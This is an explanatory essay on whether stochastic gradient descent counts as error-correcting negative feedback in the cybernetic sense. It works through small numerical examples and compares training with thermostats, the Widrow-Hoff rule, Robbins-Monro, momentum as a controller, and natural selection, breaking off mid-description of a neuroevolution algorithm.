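# Stochastic gradient descent as error-correcting feedback on its loss

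## What does a training step do, and what did cyberneticians mean by feedback?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognisers. A neural network contains a great many adjustable numbers. To set them, a computer runs the network on examples, calculates how wrong the outputs are, works out which way to move each number to reduce the error, and moves all the numbers a little that way. It then repeats these steps, often many thousands of times.

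Training looks a lot like the error-correcting machinery that a few mathematicians, engineers and physiologists began to study together in the 1940s, in the field they came to call cybernetics. Thermostats, steam-engine governors and homing torpedoes are examples. Training is also often compared to natural selection, which likewise produces things that work without anyone designing the details. How well either comparison holds depends on exactly what happens in a training step and what "feedback" means.

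### One training step

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, written together as θ. With θ fixed, the network is a function that computes an output from an input through successive layers of arithmetic. This computation is the forward pass. The training code then uses the outputs and the training data to compute a loss, a number that training is set up to make small. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss is often the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. For a language model, the loss increases as the model gives a lower probability to the word that actually came next.

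There are many training examples, and the loss in the code usually averages over them. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the standard form, which with L for the loss and ℓᵢ for the loss on example i reads

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

This average is the stated loss. Its gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. A slope of 3 means that raising that parameter by a tiny amount raises the loss by three times that amount, so the parameter should go down. The update therefore subtracts the gradient, scaled by a factor η, the learning rate:

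θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The smallest possible network has a single parameter, θ, that multiplies the input. Suppose the one training example has input 2 and right answer 6, so the correct θ is 3. If θ starts at 1, the forward pass gives 2, and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so θ should rise. With a learning rate η of 0.05, it rises to 1.8, which brings the output to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. The next step takes θ to 2.28, a smaller move with the same η, because the slope has shrunk along with the error. If η were 0.3, the first step would raise θ to 5.8 and the loss to 31.36, higher than at the start.

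Finding the slopes for millions of parameters by nudging each one in turn would take millions of forward passes. Backpropagation avoids this by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, starting from the output. One such backward pass yields the slope for every parameter, using computation comparable to that of the forward pass. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) singles out this efficiency as the brilliance of the algorithm. So a training step is a forward pass, a backward pass and an update.

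*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes training a small network with 20 hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output) for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.03, using all the training points at each step. The final loss was 0.0105 on those points and 0.0093 on a separate set of test points. The program also computed the test loss at every step, but only to monitor training, not to update the parameters.

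Full-batch gradient descent uses all the data at every step, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of examples. SGD instead estimates the gradient from a small random sample, the mini-batch. Strictly, SGD refers only to samples of one example, and the method is otherwise called mini-batch gradient descent. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) follows this usage, but practitioners mostly call both SGD. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the full gradient. The difference between the estimate and the full gradient on a particular step is the gradient noise.

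The noise persists near the minimum. Dive into Deep Learning demonstrates this by adding random noise to the exact gradient of a simple bowl-shaped function of two variables, whose lowest point is (0, 0). After 50 steps with η at 0.1, one run was at about (0.23, −0.08), and more steps would have kept it wandering instead of settling. Lowering η during training reduces the wandering, but lowering it too fast leaves the run stuck short of the minimum. With an exponentially decaying rate, a run was still at about (−0.76, −0.12) after 1,000 steps. Practitioners therefore use schedules for η.

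One full pass through the training data is an epoch. Programs usually shuffle the data and go through it in the shuffled order, since drawing n examples at random from n with replacement would leave out about 37% of them. Small networks may train for thousands of epochs. Most language-model pretraining goes through its text about once, which is called one-pass training.

In *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), training the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from random starting values took 18,865 steps. Each step used 525,312 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of about 9.9 billion. Three processor cards processed each step's tokens in nine instalments, then updated the parameters once. Fleuret explains in *Stochastic gradient descent* that summing gradients over small batches before updating saves memory.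 The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over the first 700 steps, then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

That run used AdamW rather than plain SGD as its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, uses them to scale each parameter's step, and also shrinks many of the weights slightly at every step. The forward and backward passes are the same, but the update no longer follows the formula above exactly.

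### Feedback as the 1943 essay defined it

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project did not succeed, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between a present state and an intended one. Engineers had long known about such systems, but applying the same analysis to machines, animals and people was new, and the thinking of the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth was important to this step.

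In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) treat any object as having inputs and outputs, and deliberately ignore its internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of the object relative to its surroundings. They then classify behaviour by a series of yes-or-no distinctions, each of which divides the "yes" class of the one before.

| Question about the behaviour | Yes | No |
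|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can an observer interpret it as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless, or random: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal modify it while it is under way? | Feedback: the same torpedo | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba, a bloodhound on a trail |

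The second row is the least secure. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They admit that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague and that the definition is of little use as an operational test, and philosophers have since objected to it. They keep it because some cases are very clear. A clock runs in an orderly way and its maker had a purpose in building it, but it doesn't move towards any final condition. A person can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random, and nothing in the gun's own performance determines which. By contrast, the goal of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is part of how the machine behaves.

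Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, it covers any apparatus that returns some of its output energy as input, such as an electrical amplifier with feedback. The returned portion has the same sign as the original signal and adds to it, so this positive feedback does not correct errors. In the narrower sense, which the essay adopts, an object's "margin of error" at a given time, measured against a "relatively specific goal", controls its behaviour. This is negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. The essay's last page defines the error more precisely as the difference between the object's state at any time and the final state that counts as the purpose.

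A snake's strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably have no time to run from eye to brain to muscle before it ends, so the snake cannot correct its aim during the strike. The torpedo receives signals from its target all the way in. Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, which seems to conflict with their having a class of purposeful behaviour without any. The two are consistent only if a signal at some time is enough, since the snake had to see the frog before it struck but received nothing from the frog afterwards.

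Behavior can count as feedback without involving prediction. An amoeba's behavior qualifies, although the amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to and there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. Prediction also comes in degrees. A cat chasing a mouse predicts only the mouse's path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

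None of this requires the future to act on the past, because the torpedo turns in response to its current error. "Teleology", explanation by purposes, had a bad reputation in science largely because people took it to mean a cause that comes later than its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues drop that implication and use "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which can be deterministic.

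### The parts of a loop

A household thermostat is the usual illustration, and Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, uses it too. It is 50°F outside, the thermostat has been holding the house at about 55°F, and at six in the morning the setting jumps to 65°F. Then:

1. A sensor measures the room temperature, about 55°F.
2. The thermostat holds a reference value, its setting of 65°F.
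3. A comparison of the two gives the error signal, about 10 degrees too cold.
4. The corrective action follows: the gas valve opens, and the furnace adds heat faster than the house loses it.
5. The sensor takes a new measurement, which registers the effect of the furnace.

The fifth item makes this a loop. The furnace shuts off when the reading rises slightly above the setting. The house then cools slowly to just below the setting, and the cycle begins again.

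This thermostat responds only to the direction of the error, but the car's cruise control in the same chapter also responds to its size. In a simplified model, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade slows the car by 5 mph. A controller without feedback, which sets the throttle to 6.5 degrees for a target of 65 mph, drops to 60 mph on that hill. A controller that measures the speed and opens the throttle 10 degrees for every mph of shortfall loses only about 0.05 mph on the same hill, even though it has no information about the hill. The car settles at about 64.4 mph even on flat road, because some error has to remain to hold the throttle open, but raising the reference value a little makes up for this. Stronger correction would shrink the error further, but too much would make the loop unstable.

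A feedback loop also corrects what its sensor measures, which may not be quite what its owner cares about. One of the textbook's writers had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall that holds his thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, so the heating stays off and his study gets very cold.

### Natural selection, and two questions

Natural selection is the differential reproduction of heritable variants. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often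 and leave more offspring, who inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads through the population. Lewontin points out that selection doesn't require competition for a scarce resource, since it also occurs between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, so long as one divides faster than the other. Philosophers still dispute the exact conditions for selection, partly because a population can satisfy Lewontin's principles and yet remain at equilibrium without evolving.

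The first question is whether SGD is negative feedback in the 1943 sense, with an identifiable error signal, and whether that description fits SGD more literally than it fits natural selection. It has to be asked again for models trained on rewards. The second question is what the goal would be. The training code specifies a loss, but the parameters move in finite steps, along noisy gradient estimates, under optimizers that reshape each step. Does the process pursue the stated loss or something else? If something else, in what sense is training directed at a goal?

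## Where is the error signal in gradient descent?

The network with a single parameter, which multiplies an input of 2 and should output 6, is small enough to show every part of the loop. Write the parameter as w, the usual letter for a weight, so that the output is ŷ = wx, with x = 2 and a right answer y = 6. Let w start at 1 and η be 0.1, and let the loss be half the squared error, L = ½(y − wx)². (The ½ only tidies the derivative. It halves the gradient, the doubled η makes up for that, and w takes the same path as before.)

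Call the error e = y − wx. The slope of the loss is then dL/dw = −ex, so each update adds ηex to w:

| Step | Weight w | Output wx | Error e | Change to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | +0.48 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.44 | +0.288 |
| 4 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.864 | +0.173 |

The new error is y − (w + ηex)x = (1 − ηx²)e. Here ηx² is 0.4, so each step multiplies the error by 0.6, and after ten steps it is about 0.024. With η at 0.25 the first step would remove the error entirely, and with η above 0.5 the error would grow.

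All five parts of the thermostat have counterparts in this example. The forward pass measures the output, the training data supply the reference value of 6, a subtraction gives the error signal, the change to w is the corrective action, and the next forward pass measures its effect. As with the cruise control, the correction shrinks as the error shrinks. The 1943 definition fits the case of one weight, one example and a squared loss, but it is harder to apply to larger models and other losses.

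### Error times input

The change to w is the learning rate times the error times the input. This is called the Widrow-Hoff rule. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes Adaline, a machine whose operator applied the rule by hand. Sixteen toggle switches in a four-by-four grid set the input pattern, each contributing +1 or −1. The machine multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added a seventeenth weight as a constant, and showed the sum on a meter. Another switch held the desired output, and flipping it made the meter show the error instead. The operator then changed all 17 weights by equal amounts, each in the direction that reduced the error, until the error was zero, and went on to the next pattern.

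Gradient descent changes every weight by the same magnitude here, because error times input has the same size for every weight when all the inputs are +1 or −1. Widrow and Hoff derive the slope of the squared error on one pattern as −2 × input × error, and point out that the procedure therefore requires no squaring, averaging or differentiation. This is SGD with one example per step, done by hand. Reducing the error to zero at every step corresponds to an η of 0.25 in the one-weight example.

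Removing the whole error on one pattern worsens the fit to the others. By Widrow and Hoff's formula, an Adaline that does this with each fresh pattern ends up with a mean squared error 50% above the lowest that any weights could give. Removing half the error each time would cut the excess to 25% but double the number of patterns needed for adaptation.

They also trained the machine on very little data. They made 100 noisy versions of the letters X, T, C and J on a three-by-three grid, chose ten at random, repeated those ten until the weights settled, and then tested on all 100. Four such trials gave 25, 19, 20 and 28 mistakes, compared with 12 for weights adapted to the full set. The loop removed only the error it measured, which was the error on the ten training patterns.

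The reference value doesn't have to be correct. Widrow and Winter's 1988 article *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition* defines the error signal as the difference between the output and a "desired response". One of its examples is a modem that uses the rule to undo distortion on a telephone line. During a call the modem has no copy of the transmitted bits to compare with, so it rounds its output to the nearest permitted value and uses that as the desired response. Wrong guesses push the weights the wrong way, but most guesses are right, and they become more accurate as the weights improve.

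A language model predicts a probability for every word in its vocabulary rather than a single number. Its last layer gives each word a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If qₖ is the probability of word k, and word j actually came next, the loss is the cross-entropy, −log qⱼ. Its slope with respect to the score of word k is qₖ − pₖ, where the target pₖ is 1 for word j and 0 for every other word. This follows because the loss equals the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, minus the score of word j. The slope of the logarithm with respect to any word's score is that word's probability, and subtracting the score of word j lowers the slope by 1 for word j only.

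The output error is the predicted probability minus the target. Jackson concludes on his personal website that cross-entropy is just like squared error, provided the gradient is taken with respect to the scores and not the probabilities. If the model gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second word comes next, the slopes of the loss with respect to their scores are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. The update raises the second word's score and lowers the other two, the first more than the third because the model gave it more probability. The slope for a weight in the last layer is the slope for the score it feeds into, multiplied by the weight's input. This is the Widrow-Hoff rule again with the sign reversed.

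### Carrying the error back through the layers

Widrow and Winter remark that the output layer is simple to adapt because the training data give a desired response for each of its units. The data give no desired response for the hidden units in earlier layers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the procedure that made hidden layers trainable in practice. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce a measure of the difference between the network's actual and desired outputs.

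Splitting the single weight in two is enough to show the mechanism. Let the first layer compute h = w₁x and the second compute ŷ = w₂h, with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. The input is still 2, so h is 1, the output is 2 and the error is 4. The backward pass then runs as follows:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is −4, the error with its sign reversed.
2. The slope for w₂ is −4 times its input h, which is −4.
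3. The slope with respect to h is −4 times the weight that h passes through, w₂, which is −8.
4. The slope for w₁ is −8 times its input x, which is −16.

With η at 0.01, w₂ becomes 2.04 and w₁ becomes 0.66, and the output moves from 2 to about 2.69.

In a real network, a hidden unit usually feeds many others. The slope of the loss with respect to the hidden unit's total input is the sum of those units' slopes, each multiplied by the connecting weight, times the slope of the hidden unit's activation function, the nonlinear function it applies to that input. Each weight's gradient is the slope at the unit it feeds times the input it multiplies. Every layer's gradient therefore has the Widrow-Hoff form of error times input, but hidden layers use an error propagated back from the output instead of one measured directly.

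Below the output layer, though, "error" means a sensitivity. The −8 at h is the rate at which the loss would change if h moved and the downstream weights stayed fixed. It is not the difference between h and a correct value, because h has no single correct value. An h of 3 with w₂ at 2 gives an output of 6, and so does an h of 6 with w₂ at 1.

That assumption is false on every step because all the weights move at once. With η at 0.1, w₂ would go to 2.4 and w₁ to 2.1. Either change alone would bring the output closer to 6, but together they take it to 10.08, slightly further from 6 than it was at the start.

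### What goes round the loop

Nothing in any of these updates uses the value of the loss. Add 1,000 to L and every slope stays the same, and so does every step. A training program could omit the number altogether and begin the backward pass from the output error. (Training on rewards differs here, because the number itself scales the update.)

The loop therefore stops changing the weights where the gradient is zero, whatever the loss is there. If the one-weight network is trained on two examples with input 2, one with the right answer 6 and the other with 4, the average gradient is zero at w = 2.5. The output there is 5, each example is off by 1, and the loss is 0.5, but full-batch gradient descent makes no further change. A language model trained on a context that is followed by "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time settles at those probabilities, if it can represent them, with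 a loss of about 0.61. Each single example still produces an error at that point, because the target for "tea" is 1 or 0 while the model's probability is 0.7. The corrections cancel only on average, and the remainder in a small sample is gradient noise.

The gradient can also be zero when the error is large. Hasan and Holleman (2021), in *Training Neural Networks Using the Property of Negative Feedback*, tried SGD on a function that rises in steps. Between the jumps, a small change to the weight does not change the output, so the slope is zero and SGD could not reduce the error.

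Widrow and Hoff had already drawn this distinction in control engineers' terms, describing an adaptive system as a "worker" that makes predictions and a "boss" that adjusts the worker. They write that the error signal in the boss's loop is the gradient of the mean squared error. "Error" therefore refers to two quantities. The output error is the difference between an output and its label for a single example. The gradient combines the output errors, weighted by how much each parameter affects them, and the update drives the gradient towards zero.

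Zero gradient is an odd reference value because the gradient is also zero at the top of a hill. Near a point θ* where the gradient vanishes, the slope along one direction is roughly c(θ − θ*), where c is the curvature, and one step multiplies the distance from θ* by 1 − ηc. In the worked example c is x² = 4, which gives the factor of 0.6. At a hilltop c is negative, so the factor is above 1 and the same update moves the parameter away from θ*. Gradient descent is therefore negative feedback only along directions in which the loss curves upwards, and positive feedback along those in which it curves downwards. This is why runs end up in valleys even though the update contains no term for how low the loss is.

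### A procedure with a target level

Statisticians usually trace SGD to Robbins and Monro's *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951). Their procedure has an explicit error signal, which SGD lacks. An experimenter chooses a level x and observes a noisy response y, whose unknown average rises with x. The aim is to find the level at which the average response equals a given number α. After the nth trial, the experimenter moves x by aₙ(α − yₙ), where α − yₙ is the error and aₙ is a step size that shrinks from trial to trial.

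Robbins and Monro apply their method to tests that give only a yes or a no, as in measuring the strength of a drug. Suppose an experimenter wants the dose to which 90% of subjects respond, so α is 0.9. A response counts as 1 and lowers the next dose by 0.1aₙ, while no response counts as 0 and raises it by 0.9aₙ. At the right dose, nine small reductions balance one large increase on average. Robbins and Monro prove that the doses converge on the right one if the step sizes aₙ have an infinite sum, so that the procedure can reach a distant answer, and their squares have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise dies away. The choice aₙ = 1/n meets both conditions.

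Replacing the response with a minibatch gradient and setting α to 0 turns the Robbins-Monro update into SGD. This removes the choice of target. An experimenter can look for the 90% dose or the 50% dose, but someone training a network can't use the update rule to aim for a loss of 0.2, because the target is always zero and applies to the slope. Robbins and Monro also assume that the average response crosses α at a single point, whereas the gradient of a neural network's loss may vanish at many points.

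### Gradient descent as a controller

Control theorists draw gradient descent as a standard feedback diagram with two boxes. In *Tannenbaum's Gain-Margin Optimization Meets Polyak's Heavy-Ball Algorithm* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the first box takes in the current parameters and returns the negative gradient, with no memory of earlier steps. The second multiplies the negative gradient by η and adds the result to a running total, which is the parameters. Engineers call the second box an accumulator, the step-by-step equivalent of an integrator.

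An accumulator keeps its total when its input falls to zero, so the parameters can stay at the minimum with no gradient. The cruise control had no accumulator, so it settled just short of its target speed. Wu and colleagues apply the internal model principle, a theorem from control theory by which a loop must contain an accumulator to follow a constant reference of unknown size.

The reference in their diagram is the minimiser θ*, which training is supposed to find. No component stores it, yet the comparison still takes place. In the worked example, the negative slope ex equals x²(3 − w), or 4(3 − w). At w = 1 the computer gets 8 by multiplying an error of 4 by an input of 2. It never uses the number 3, but 8 is four times the distance from w to 3. For bowl-shaped losses of this kind, the gradient measures how far the weights are from the minimiser, scaled by the curvature. This seems to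 me the strongest reason for calling it an error signal in the 1943 sense, though the reason weakens as the loss becomes less bowl-shaped.

The diagram also shows what momentum adds. Polyak's heavy-ball method repeats part of the previous move at each step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁) − η∇L(θₜ).

Momentum leaves the gradient box unchanged and turns the other box into a controller that also remembers the last change. Wu and colleagues treat the curvature of the loss as an amplification unknown to the controller's designer. If the curvature is 100 times greater in the steepest direction than in the shallowest, one controller has to handle every curvature in that range. With the best single η, plain gradient descent multiplies the error in the worst direction by about 0.98 per step, by the same arithmetic that gave 0.6 above. The best heavy-ball settings reach about 0.82. In the long run, each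 thousandfold reduction in error takes about 345 steps with plain gradient descent and about 35 with momentum. Wu and colleagues derive this optimum from a problem that the control theorist Allen Tannenbaum had solved for feedback systems in general, and show that cycling the settings periodically cannot improve on it.

These results are exact for bowl-shaped losses and full gradients. *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (Moalemi and Forbes, 2026) covers a wider class that includes some losses with bumps, again by placing a linear controller in negative feedback with the gradient. For plain gradient descent, it recovers the familiar limit on η, which is 0.5 in the worked example. Its main theorem concludes that the gradient goes to zero, which does not guarantee that the parameters reach the minimum. For example, θ²/(θ² + 1) is flat only at 0, but its slope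 also approaches zero as θ grows. The paper's proof of convergence to the minimum therefore also assumes a single flat point and a gradient that does not approach zero far from it. Neural network losses generally have many flat points, so this convergence guarantee does not apply to them, although the diagram still describes the updates.

Some control engineers would not describe training as feedback. In *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) class solving an optimisation problem offline, on known data, as feedforward, and they list machine learning among the fields that work this way. They use "feedback" for an algorithm connected to a physical system, such as a power grid. The algorithm measures the system's actual output, which lets it correct for unmodelled disturbances.

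The disagreement is about where to draw the boundary of the system. Suppose a fault resets w from 2.28 to 0 in the middle of the worked example. The next forward pass gives an error of 6, the update adds 1.2, and w heads back towards 3. A program that replayed the remaining changes from an undisturbed run would leave w at only 0.72. Training therefore passes the engineer's test for feedback with respect to the parameters. It fails the test with respect to the world where people later use the model, because the parameters stay fixed after training and, like the snake in mid-strike, receive no error signal.

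Hauswirth and colleagues support one part of the account above. Their gradient controllers run without an external set-point and settle where the gradient of a cost is zero, so the lack of a chosen target level does not by itself prevent a loop from counting as error-correcting feedback.

### Where the loss value does steer training

People and programs can still use the value of the loss, even though the update does not. In the most direct use, which Widrow and Hoff describe, an operator watches a meter that shows the mean squared error and adjusts the settings until the reading is as low as possible. An automatic version changes each setting by a fixed amount, measures the error before and after, and uses the difference as the slope.

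| Practice | What it compares | What it changes | Who closes the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning by meter | Readings before and after an adjustment | The weights themselves | An operator, or an automatic search |
| Line search | The loss at several trial step lengths | The length of the step | The optimizer's code |
| Early stopping | The loss on held-out examples now and at its best so far | Whether training continues | A rule in the training script, or a person |
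| Restarting after a loss spike | The current loss and its recent level | The run goes back to saved parameters, often with a lower η | Usually engineers watching the run, sometimes a monitoring program |

Practitioners rarely use line search on large networks because each trial step length requires another forward pass and the loss on one minibatch is noisy. The other two practices are common, but they affect training only occasionally and from outside the update rule, while the gradient affects every step.

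Even these outer loops mostly respond to comparisons between loss values. Adding 1,000 to the loss would not change line search or early stopping. It could keep a spike alarm that looks for a threefold jump from going off, because a rise from 2 to 6 would become a rise from 1,002 to 1,006. None of these loops requires a loss of zero, and early stopping often ends a run while the training loss is still falling.

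### Does negative feedback imply backpropagation?

Hasan and Holleman present gradient descent as a special case of a feedback method based on circuit design. If an amplifier with very high gain has a function in its feedback path, its output settles at the value that makes the function match the incoming signal, so the circuit computes the function's inverse. They put the network in the feedback path, feed in the right answer, and read off the weights as the output. The loop then adjusts the weights to make the network produce the right answer.

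Such a loop is stable only if each correction moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Raising a weight may raise or lower the output, depending on the sign of the slope β = ∂ŷ/∂w, so Hasan and Holleman multiply the error by the sign of β. Multiplying by β itself gives gradient descent on the squared error. They observe that any odd power of β would also work, since it has the same sign. The stability argument therefore determines the direction of each correction but not its size.

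The size of the multiplier applied to each error affects where the loop settles, as well as how fast. Suppose the one-weight model, where β is simply x, has two examples that no single weight can fit: input 2 with right answer 6, and input 1 with right answer 0. If each error is multiplied by β, the corrections balance at w = 2.4. With only the sign of β they balance at w = 2, and with β cubed at about 2.82. All three loops are stable, but only the one that settles at 2.4 minimises the squared error. Choosing β over the other two multipliers therefore requires the goal of minimising squared error, which gradient descent already assumes.

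Unlike backpropagation, the version for deep networks sends the output error to earlier layers through the signs of the weights instead of their values. A classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained this way for ten epochs, reached 94% accuracy on test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Hasan and Holleman do not report the accuracy of the same network trained with gradient descent, and they say the method is sensitive to the starting weights.

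They also found that their method works better when they multiply the error by the input itself instead of only its sign, which restores the input factor of the Widrow-Hoff rule. One clear advantage of their method is that it reduced the error on the step-shaped function where SGD failed, because the sign of the correction is still available where the gradient is zero. Negative feedback is therefore a broader category than gradient descent, since a training method can use it without using gradients.

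## Is this feedback more literal than natural selection's?

In natural selection, the change comes before the test. A wolf pup gets slightly longer legs than its mother through inheritance and mutation, and the effect on how much prey it catches comes later. In gradient descent, the program first measures the error of the current weights, then works out a change from that error. Training is the more literal case of feedback mostly because of this difference in order. But selection can correct errors too, and under some conditions the two processes have the same average motion.

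### The two loops side by side

Lewontin's two strains of bacteria, growing in more broth than they can use, are about the simplest case of selection. Suppose they start in equal numbers, and each hour strain A doubles while strain B grows by a factor of 1.8. Strain A makes up about 53% of the flask after one hour and about 74% after ten. The table compares this with one training step of the one-weight network, which outputs 2 when the right answer is 6.

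| Part of the loop | One-weight network | Two strains in a flask |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The forward pass computes the output, 2 | None: each cell divides at its own rate |
| Reference value | The right answer, 6, in the training data | None |
| Error signal | 6 − 2 = 4 | None: the growth rates differ, but nothing computes the difference |
| Corrective action | The program adds η × 4 × 2 to the weight | Strain A's share rises from 50% to 53% |
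| Next round | The next forward pass uses the new weight | The next hour starts from the new shares |

The columns match only in the last row. Strain A would double every hour with or without strain B, so its growth does not depend on distance from any goal.

Other cases of selection look much more like correction. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if 40 males and 60 females produce 120 offspring, the average male has three and the average female two. Parents who tend to have sons then get more grandchildren, and genes for having sons spread until the sexes are about equal in number. If males become the majority, parents who tend to have daughters get more grandchildren instead. The population does not store the 1:1 ratio anywhere, just as gradient descent does not store its minimiser. A departure from the ratio still produces a change that reduces the departure, which is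 negative feedback.

So training and selection both correct errors, but the error takes effect at different points. In the network, the error of 4 enters the formula for the new weight. In the animal population, a shortage of males affects which genes spread but not which mutations arise, so a mutation that worsens the shortage is as likely to occur as one that relieves it.

### Right answers and scores

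Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, distinguish instructive from evaluative feedback. Instructive feedback gives the correct response, whatever the learner did, while evaluative feedback rates the learner's response without showing whether another would have been better.

Thorndike's puzzle boxes are the classic example of learning from evaluative feedback. In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike put food in view of cats shut in boxes that opened when the cat performed a particular action, such as clawing a loop of string. The cats scratched and bit at everything until they happened to do it. Over repeated trials, their escape times fell, in one case from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. A cat could learn from the open door that something it had just done had worked, but nobody showed it the correct action.

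Supervised training gives instructive feedback because every example comes with its right answer. Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives "coffee" the highest probability and the next word is "tea". The update raises the score of "tea", even if the model had given it a probability of one in a million. A program that learned only that "coffee" was wrong would still have 49,999 candidates. In the one-weight network, the instruction is the target, 6, and the program subtracts the output, 2, to get an error of +4. The loss alone, ½(6 − 2)² = 8, would be purely evaluative feedback. An output of 10 has the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't show which way to move the weight.

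People in the field have often blurred this distinction. Widrow and Hoff described Adaline in terms of reward and punishment, although its operator set a switch to the right answer for every pattern. In 1973, Widrow and two colleagues changed the rule so that a machine could learn blackjack from success and failure alone, which they called learning with a critic instead of learning with a teacher.

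Natural selection gives coarse evaluative feedback. The number of pups a wolf leaves depends on all its traits together, including its legs and its hearing. If a long-legged wolf with poor hearing leaves many pups, the genes for poor hearing spread along with those for long legs, at least until mating separates them. Similarly, when a programmer evolves a tic-tac-toe player by keeping whichever strategy wins the most games, every part of a winning strategy gets credit, including its replies to positions that never came up.

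Thorndike's cats tried different actions and learned to connect the successful one with a particular box. Natural selection involves trying alternatives but, as most people understand it, not learning to connect each successful one with a particular situation. Supervised training involves only that learning, because a program that is given the right answer does not need to try wrong ones.

However, the label gives the right answer only for the output layer. Backpropagation gives each weight in the earlier layers a slope, which is less informative than a right answer but much more informative than a score. For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, one backward pass computes 124 million slopes, whereas one measurement of the loss gives a single number.

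### The same slope from two scores

Enough scores can replace an error signal. The one-weight network has loss L = ½(6 − 2w)², and at w = 1 backpropagation gives a slope of −4 × 2 = −8. A programmer could also run the network at w = 1.1 and w = 0.9, where the losses are 7.22 and 8.82. Dividing the difference in loss by the difference in weight gives (7.22 − 8.82)/0.2 = −8.

This finite-difference calculation never computes the error of 4. Someone could do it with only the two losses, without access to the network or the right answer. Purely evaluative feedback, collected twice, has produced the same number that backpropagation computes from instructive feedback. The match is exact here because the loss is a parabola. For other losses it is approximate, and it improves as the trial points move closer together. So perhaps selection is another way of doing gradient descent.

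Under six conditions, this is provably true on average:

1. Every genome has a fixed fitness score, whatever other genomes are around.
2. A genome is a list of continuous numbers, and the list never changes length.
3. Mutations of a given size are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population is one parent with two offspring, one of which becomes the next parent, and higher fitness never lowers an offspring's chance of being the one.
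6. Offspring inherit from one parent only.

The proof pairs each mutation with its opposite. The two are equally likely, and because they are tiny, if one raises fitness, the other lowers it by the same amount. The one that raises fitness survives more often. Averaging over all such pairs cancels the sideways movements and leaves a step in the direction that raises fitness fastest. If fitness is the negative of the loss, this average step is a step of gradient descent.

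Real organisms meet none of these conditions exactly. The sex ratio violates the first, since the value of having sons depends on how many males there already are. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and its length changes when a stretch duplicates. Some mutations are more common than others, which tilts the average step away from the gradient. The last two conditions matter less, because the proof also works for large populations if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next appears. It also works for sexual populations if all their genes eventually mix, though this rules out a split into separate species.

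Even when all six conditions hold, they guarantee only the direction of the average step. In SGD the length of the average step is proportional to the slope, but under selection it need not be, because any survival rule that never disfavours the fitter offspring satisfies the fifth condition.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, get the length as well, by choosing a particular survival rule. Neuroevolution means training neural networks by mutation and selection. Their version uses a single network, and repeats three steps:

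1. Add an independent random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every parameter.
2. Measure the change in the loss, ΔL.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss did not rise. If it rose, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔL), and otherwise go back to the old parameters.

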